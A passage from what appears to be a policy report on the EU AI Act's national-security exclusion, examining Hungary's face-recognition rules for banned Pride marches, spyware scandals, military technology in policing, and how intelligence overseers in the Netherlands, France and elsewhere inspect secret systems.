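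That argument is strongest for covert tools. It is much weaker for prison scores that predict reoffending or software that ranks visa applications, because people cannot avoid these assessments just by knowing they exist. Knowing about the software could, however, help an applicant challenge a refusal. Article 49 puts covert and routine systems in the same closed section.

Providers also leave out of the closed section how a system works and what data it uses, and the public cannot see the little that remains. Publishing a product's name, its purpose and the agency that uses it would seldom endanger an investigation. Lawmakers could make these details public by default and let an agency ask its supervisor to hide a particular entry. This would protect a specialised unit without concealing every border agency's software.

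Police lobbying may help explain why the law is stricter than that. In a document that Statewatch obtained, the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior police officers, took credit for changing the Council's position on mandatory publication of police AI. The group had a reason to exaggerate its influence, so the document is better evidence of what police wanted than of their effect on the Council.

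### What a missing entry means

An entry in the database is good evidence that an authority has a system, because an authority has little reason to declare one it does not have. It is weaker evidence of what the system does, since the provider writes the description. For example, an entry might describe a product that scores travellers as support for border officers, which could be true even if officers almost never overrule the score.

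A missing entry is much harder to interpret. The agency may have no such system, or use it only for national security. The system may be a number-plate reader or another tool outside Annex III, or an older product that does not yet have to comply. Or the agency may have broken the law. An outsider usually cannot tell which explanation is correct, and cannot even see whether an entry for a police or border system is missing.

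Supervisors can find missing entries by comparing the closed section of the register with other records. A procurement notice might show that a border agency bought software for assessing travellers, or a ministry's budget might include a licence for face recognition. If the supervisor finds no matching entry, it can ask the agency why. The AI Office could make the same comparison across all member states, but it would usually have to leave questioning the agency to the national authority.

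## What investigations and inspections have found

Authorities write their own register entries, so evidence of what they leave out has to come from others, including journalists, campaigners and security researchers. A few official bodies are also allowed to enter intelligence services and read their files. The most detailed recent case concerns ordinary policing in Hungary, where the government set out its plans in a published law but did not disclose the technical details.

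### Hungary's ban on Pride marches

On 18 March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban Budapest Pride, the annual march for the rights of gay, bisexual and transgender people, and use face recognition on anyone who marched anyway. The *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), written for the United Nations by Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, says the ban relied on a 2021 law that restricted children's access to content about homosexuality and gender change. Joining a banned march became a petty offence with a fine of up to €500, which the state could collect like a tax after 30 days, even during an appeal. Organisers and anyone who covered their face at a demonstration risked up to a year in prison.

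Police had been allowed to use face recognition in criminal investigations since 2015, and since 2024 for petty offences that carried a prison sentence. The 2025 amendments extended it to every petty offence, including those punishable only with a fine. The matching works in four steps:

1. Police open a petty-offence procedure, which they can do on the spot during a march.
2. They take a face from a police camera, CCTV or any other recording and send it to a system that the Ministry of Energy operates.
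3. The system turns the face into a biometric template and compares it with the templates in a national register.
4. It returns the five closest matches, from which police may select a suspect.

No judge has to approve the search, and the law sets no limit on how many people one procedure can cover. Normally at least four of the five matches will be the wrong person, so correct identification depends heavily on the officer's choice.

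*Hungary's Pride ban*, a briefing for the European Parliament (De Groot, 2025), reports that Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, twice made the police reconsider a ban and then upheld one on 20 June. The mayor of Budapest held the march as a city event anyway. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* puts the turnout at 200,000 to 300,000. The authorities announced they would not pursue participants, but police investigated the mayor. In Pécs, the only other city with an annual Pride march, the organiser defied a ban and police questioned him as a criminal suspect.

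It is less clear whether the police identified anyone by their face. ECNL says that people spotted face-recognition vans at both marches, and Prabu and Wisniak (2026) write in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* that Hungary deployed the technology against protesters. The vans are evidence that police brought the equipment, but not that they compared any faces. Fines would have left paperwork showing such comparisons, but the decision in Budapest was not to fine participants.

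Between March and July 2025, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union sent freedom-of-information requests to the police, two ministries, the forensic institute and the data protection authority. It asked for the software's brand, accuracy, speed and capacity, and was refused. Police bodies said they kept no statistics on wrongful identifications. In July the group complained to the data protection authority that the refusals broke the constitutional right to public information.

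### Whether Hungary broke the AI Act

Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, told Euronews (2025) that the plan was illegal and called Hungary the law's "first big test". He argued that police may not use biometric cameras on peaceful protesters who have no link to serious crime. He is right about live recognition, since attending a banned march is not one of the serious offences for which the Act allows it.

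The dispute is over whether the Hungarian system counts as live. ECNL's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* argues that it does, and contrasts it with a retrospective system, whose input material is created independently of the search. The three Hungarian groups similarly argue that the system works almost in real time, because police can film a march, open a procedure and run the comparison on the spot. But the law also lets police run the comparison weeks later on stored footage, which the ban does not cover.

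For face matching done after the event, the AI Act will forbid untargeted searches with no link to a criminal offence. Joining a banned march was a petty offence, so this rule might have protected the marchers, but it is among the high-risk duties that the Omnibus postponed to December 2027. Human-rights law is clearer. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), as De Groot notes, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to private life by using face recognition to identify and arrest peaceful protesters over a misdemeanour. The court's reasoning applies to both live and later searches.

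The law therefore permitted something the AI Act very probably bans, but nobody outside the police can prove that the police did it. The campaigners could not get the name of the software. The system's logs would settle most of the question if they record when officers took and compared each image, and an inspector with access could read them in a day.

Prabu and Wisniak report that Hungary had not invoked national security by February 2026, though they think it easily could have. The claim would have been weak, because police would have used the system to collect fines. The government also had less need to make it, because it defended its ban on the demonstration under an April 2025 constitutional amendment that puts children's right to protection above every other right except the right to life. The best-known European case of AI used against a public demonstration therefore did not involve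 the exclusion. The Act's ban on live recognition already applied, and the difficulty was getting it enforced.

### The Commission's response

The Act gave the AI Office no role in this case. A ministry ran the system for the police, no general-purpose model was known to be involved, and Hungarian authorities were responsible for supervision. The Commission could still bring infringement proceedings against Hungary.

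At first, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission would not hesitate to act, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. De Groot reports that the Commission condemned Hungary's law as a violation of the right to assemble, the AI Act and EU privacy rules. When asked about the AI Act itself, a spokesperson was more careful, saying that legality would depend on whether police used live or retrospective facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

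An open letter of June 2025, published by epicenter.works (2025) and signed by more than 40 organisations, asked the Commission to open infringement proceedings and to request technical details of the system from Hungary. The request for technical details was the more useful one, because the Commission's answer depended on a technical fact. Before the march in Pécs, three groups repeated the call in ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025). The Dutch government also urged the Commission to act and objected specifically to the face-recognition rules, which is rare between governments.

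No infringement case under the AI Act is publicly known to have followed. A year after the law passed, ECNL described the use of face recognition in Hungary as unchallenged. The Commission had reasons to be cautious. Powers to enforce the ban started only in August 2026, and a case against a law that police might never have used in the forbidden way would have been harder to win. The Commission was also already suing Hungary over the 2021 law.

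Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, declined to refer questions to the Court of Justice in two of its 2025 judgments. In one, it considered the dispute purely internal, with no connection to EU law. In the other, it said there was no time. A supreme court that treats a dispute as purely internal can keep it from the Court of Justice indefinitely, unless the Commission brings a case itself.

### What changed in 2026

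The Commission's older case ended first. On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice, sitting as a full court, ruled that the 2021 law breached EU rules on services and data protection and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also found, for the first time, a breach of the values in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union. Wahl (2026), in *Hungary*, a chronicle of the country's legal developments, notes that the Court reserved this finding for manifest and particularly serious breaches. The judgment came nearly five years after parliament passed the law. It undermined the ground for banning Pride but did not concern face recognition.

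By then voters had removed the government, giving Péter Magyar's Tisza party 141 of 199 seats on 12 April. Prosecutors had charged the organisers of both Pride marches in February but dropped the charges on 4 June. Budapest held its march on 27 June 2026. On 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the 2021 law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026).

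The newspaper's report of the October vote does not mention the separate rules on face recognition. A month earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) had warned that the reforms were incomplete. ECNL was still seeking repeal of the face-recognition rules after the change of government. The 2025 amendment covers all petty offences, so unless parliament repeals it, police could use it even without a Pride ban, after any demonstration at which someone commits an offence punishable by a small fine.

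### When governments do claim national security

Prabu and Wisniak found two cases in which a government cited national security in response to questions about an algorithm, though neither case had much to do with security. One involves BOSCO, a program Spain has used since 2017 to decide who gets help with electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish transparency group, asked for its source code in 2018, and the government refused on national-security grounds. The Supreme Court rejected that reason in 2025 and ordered the government to give access.

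In Serbia, a candidate for EU membership, the equality commissioner asked to see an algorithm that helps distribute social benefits, after complaints that it could discriminate against Roma. The government refused, again citing national security.

Both programs predate the AI Act, and both refusals concerned access to information rather than exemption from a product law, but they give some idea of how the exclusion might work in practice. The Spanish claim failed in court, yet it kept a benefits calculator secret for seven years. A supplier or ministry that made the same argument under Article 2(3) would probably lose too, but might accept losing if the case took as long.

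### Pegasus and Predator

Spyware provides the longest record of governments using national security to resist scrutiny. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, and Predator, sold by the Intellexa group, take over a phone to copy its messages, track its location and listen through its microphone. These hacking tools are relevant here because several EU governments had to decide, under pressure, what to tell an outsider about a secret tool, more than because of any link to AI.

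Outsiders found most of the spyware victims. In July 2021 a consortium of journalists reported on a leaked list of phone numbers that NSO's clients had apparently selected, and laboratory tests found NSO's Pegasus spyware on the phones of some people on the list, including Hungarian investigative reporters. Traces of Pegasus later turned up on the phones of a Polish senator who had run the opposition's 2019 election campaign. In Greece, European Parliament technicians discovered an attempt to infect the phone of Nikos Androulakis, an MEP who soon became leader of an opposition party.

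Official accounts in Hungary and Spain both presented the surveillance as lawful. A senior politician of Hungary's ruling party admitted that the interior ministry had bought Pegasus, and in January 2022 the country's data protection authority concluded that its use had been lawful and had served national security. In Spain, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, identified at least 65 people linked to the Catalan independence movement who had been targeted with spyware. The head of the intelligence service told a closed parliamentary committee that it had monitored 18 of them with a judge's approval, but no official account has explained the targeting of the others.

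Greece weakened its independent authority for communications privacy, which had been checking phone companies' records to see whom the intelligence service was wiretapping. In January 2023 the country's chief prosecutor issued an opinion that the authority had no right to do so. That September, while the authority was considering a fine against the service, parliament replaced several of the authority's members.

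The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry in March 2022. The 1995 rules for such committees let national authorities withhold officials and documents on grounds of secrecy or national security. Governments made full use of this, and the committee got most of its evidence from victims, journalists, researchers and companies. NSO told the committee it had sold Pegasus to 14 EU countries and ended its contracts with two. Most of the 14 governments had disclosed less than that, which suggests that a supplier can sometimes be a better source than its customers.

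In June 2023 the full Parliament asked for conditions on the use of spyware and for a common legal definition of national security as a ground for surveillance. It had no power to impose either. Two years later, the Commission had not proposed a general law on spyware.

The European Media Freedom Act, whose spyware clause France and its allies fought over, has applied since August 2025. It normally requires a judge or another independent authority to approve the use of spyware against journalists in advance, and it allows such use only for serious crimes. The final version does not explicitly exclude national security, but it has a clause respecting member states' responsibilities under the treaties, and governments will probably argue about that clause.

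Poland's new government opened its predecessors' files and reported in 2024 that the state had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Researchers had identified only a handful of them. In Hungary, a June 2026 law passed by the new majority lets the country's anti-corruption authority challenge national security as a reason for avoiding public procurement rules.

### Military technology in policing and border control

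Concerns that military AI will spread to civilian use are more common than documented cases. Besliu looked at companies in EU-funded defence projects and found overlap between their military and civilian work. The Spanish company Indra leads a €13.5 million project to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks, and it also sells an AI product called IndraMind for defence operations and civil infrastructure. The German company HENSOLDT makes computers that connect military sensors to civilian aircraft. It told her that neither the computers nor the sensors had been used for civilian purposes, but declined to describe any internal controls for keeping military data separate from civilian products.

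None of this establishes that any police force runs a system from a defence project. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the EU's defence fund supports research and development "and does not go further than that". If a system were transferred to a police force, the institution that paid for the research would have no procedure for detecting it.

The best-documented transfer of software from intelligence and military use to policing in the EU began before the AI Act. The American company Palantir built its Gotham software for intelligence analysts, with early money from the CIA's investment fund, and armies also adopted it. Police in the German state of Hesse have used a version since 2017 to connect databases and find links between people. In February 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the rules for such analysis in Hesse and Hamburg because they allowed it in far too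 wide a range of situations. The court also warned that self-learning systems could produce results that nobody could trace. Hesse had to write a narrower law, but its police did not have to give up the software.

This case became public because police in Germany need a published law for such analysis, and campaigners could challenge that law. In another example, the EU's border agency, Frontex, has flown the Heron, an Israeli drone originally developed as a military aircraft, over the Mediterranean since 2021. The aircraft is well documented, but the public knows much less about the software that processes its images.

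Commercial technology also moves into military use. The Israeli company Corsight sells face recognition commercially, and Besliu reports that an Israeli military intelligence unit has used it, along with Google Photos, to help identify potential targets. After military use, a product may return to the police market with accuracy claims that nobody outside an army can check.

### Inspectors inside the secret services

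The Netherlands and France each have an official body that can see what campaigners cannot.

The Dutch review committee, CTIVD, supervises the civilian and military intelligence services. It can enter their systems, read any file and question staff. It publishes its findings, except for the secret parts, which go in an annex for ministers and a parliamentary committee. For most of its history it could only advise on whether the services had acted lawfully. Its complaints branch can now issue binding orders, and a temporary law on cyber operations has given its inspectors some binding powers since July 2024. A second Dutch body approves the most intrusive methods in advance.

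In 2022 the committee examined the commercial tools that the services use to search open sources automatically. It found that these tools reach far more personal data than the legislators had foreseen, including leaked data, and that the law lacked adequate safeguards. An outsider without the committee's access might have guessed that the services bought such tools but could not have tested them against the law. In the same year, the committee's complaints branch ordered the services to destroy five bulk datasets that they had kept too long. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom had filed the complaint, relying on the committee's own published reports.

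France's commission, the CNCTR, mostly works before surveillance starts, giving the prime minister an opinion on each request from the intelligence services. If the prime minister ignores a negative opinion, the case goes to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, and the surveillance must wait for the court's ruling unless the case is urgent. According to the commission's annual report for 2023, the services made almost 95,000 requests that year and had 24,209 people under surveillance.

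The French intelligence law of 2015 also allows programs, commonly called "the algorithms", that scan phone and internet companies' connection data for patterns that may indicate terrorism. They do not identify anyone at first. If a program flags a pattern, the services must ask the prime minister, through the commission, for permission to identify the person behind it. The commission examines the program itself before it runs, which few overseers elsewhere do. The services ran their first algorithm in 2017 and had three by 2020.

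Prabu and Wisniak describe how France has since widened these powers to cover web addresses, among other things, and in 2024 added an experiment in detecting foreign interference. They call its scope and safeguards opaque, which is fair from the outside because the patterns and the code are secret. The commission can see both, so the French public knows that someone has checked the algorithms and roughly how many there were, but has little means of judging whether they work. In 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck down an extension to organised crime, which it could do because the extension was in a public bill.

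The law also bars the commission from seeing material that foreign services have supplied, and the commission has asked for years to be allowed to check such exchanges. If a partner service ran its own model on French data and sent back a list of names, the commission might see only what the French service did after receiving it.

### How oversight differs between member states

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, an advisory body, has made the widest comparison of intelligence oversight. It published studies in 2015 and 2017 and an update in 2023, which the European Parliament requested because of the Pegasus affair. The agency collects laws and interviews officials, overseers and lawyers, but it cannot inspect intelligence services or handle complaints.

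The 2017 study found very large differences in how EU countries oversaw their intelligence services. Only seven of the 28 countries then in the EU gave their data protection authority the same powers over intelligence services as over everyone else, and in more than a third the authority had no power over them. Some countries had specialist oversight bodies with technical staff, while others relied mainly on parliamentary committees, whose members have many other duties and may belong to the governing party. Only five countries had detailed laws on the bulk surveillance of communications, the activity for which automated analysis is most useful.

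These studies compare legal powers, which may go unused even where the law is strong. For the 2017 study, the agency interviewed people in seven countries, including France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, where oversight is relatively well developed. Weaker systems were therefore studied less thoroughly. The studies also covered surveillance in general, so they do not show which overseers could examine a language model.

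### Leaks and inspections compared

| Who investigated | What they could see | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Hungarian campaigners | The published law; police vans | See the software or its logs |
| Spyware researchers | Traces on victims' phones | Prove who gave the order |
| Parliament's committee of inquiry | What witnesses and companies offered | Compel governments to answer |
| CTIVD and CNCTR | Secret files and programs | Publish most of the details, or look abroad |
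| Agency for Fundamental Rights | Laws and interviews in many countries | Inspect anything |

Outside investigators can work only with the information they can obtain. Statewatch says its study of police and border AI contains "no smoking guns". The study did find plans, such as one for an AI "centre of excellence" at the agency that runs the EU's police and migration databases. A consultancy wrote a strategy for the centre before the idea was apparently dropped. Statewatch also lists uses that studies for EU institutions had considered, such as scoring how well migrants integrate, but says that to its knowledge nobody uses AI for them.

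The negotiation records that Maggiore and colleagues obtained have the same limit. A November 2023 document shows that France wanted to keep the ability to search for a person by a sign of their religion or politics, such as a badge, if that person was involved in violent extremism. This is strong evidence that the government valued the capability, but it is not evidence that any French service had it.

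Inspectors can establish what an intelligence service does, but readers must take most of their findings on trust, and inspectors who see only the official files can miss activity that was never recorded there. In 2025, for example, WhatsApp told roughly 90 users in several countries that someone had targeted their phones with Graphite, spyware from the company Paragon. Italy's parliamentary intelligence committee examined the Italian services' records and reported in June that they had lawfully used Graphite on several activists, but that it had found no sign of its use against the journalist Francesco Cancellato. A week later, Citizen Lab confirmed that Graphite had infected the phone of one of Cancellato's colleagues. Neither the committee's review of the records nor Citizen Lab's analysis of the phone established who was responsible.

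The two kinds of evidence are most useful when one leads to the other. Bits of Freedom, for example, based a complaint on the Dutch committee's public reports, and a branch of the committee upheld it. This required an inspector who publishes, a group with lawyers and a body that can give orders, and few countries have all three.

### Does national oversight make an EU monitor unnecessary?

Governments say that national bodies already do this work. France's defence ministry made that argument in the dispute over spyware and journalists, and it deserves to be taken seriously. The Dutch and French overseers have security clearance, legal access and years of experience with the services they inspect. An EU office would start with none of these, and the treaties would probably prevent it from getting that access. Holding the secrets of 27 intelligence services in one place might also be less safe.

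The argument works much better for the Netherlands than for Europe as a whole. Hungary's data protection authority declared Pegasus lawful while the government that bought it was still in office, and Greece's communications-privacy authority lost members while it was considering a fine against the intelligence service. Oversight is therefore most likely to fail where a government is trying to entrench itself, which is also where a monitor would matter most. In Poland and Hungary, an election changed more than any overseer had, but a government that used AI well enough to keep winning elections would not face that correction.

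Timing is another weakness, as van Brakel said of the AI Act's exemptions. The Dutch committee issued its order on the bulk datasets after the services had held and searched them for years. France's prior opinions show that national law can avoid this delay, so the weakness belongs to particular systems, not to national oversight in general.

No national oversight body can inspect what intelligence services do in other countries. In 2018 the oversight bodies of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland described how they had each investigated the exchange of data on suspected jihadist fighters. They had agreed on common questions and compared methods, but secrecy laws kept them from sharing classified findings with one another. If several services bought the same AI product, or one service ran a search that would be illegal for its partner, each oversight body would see only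 its own country's part.

An EU monitor could contribute without access to secret files by asking every national oversight body each year whether it may examine an AI system's code, how many such systems it has examined, and whether the intelligence service complied. Comparing the answers would show which countries had not replied. The Agency for Fundamental Rights has made this kind of comparison three times in eight years, and governments were free to ignore its findings.
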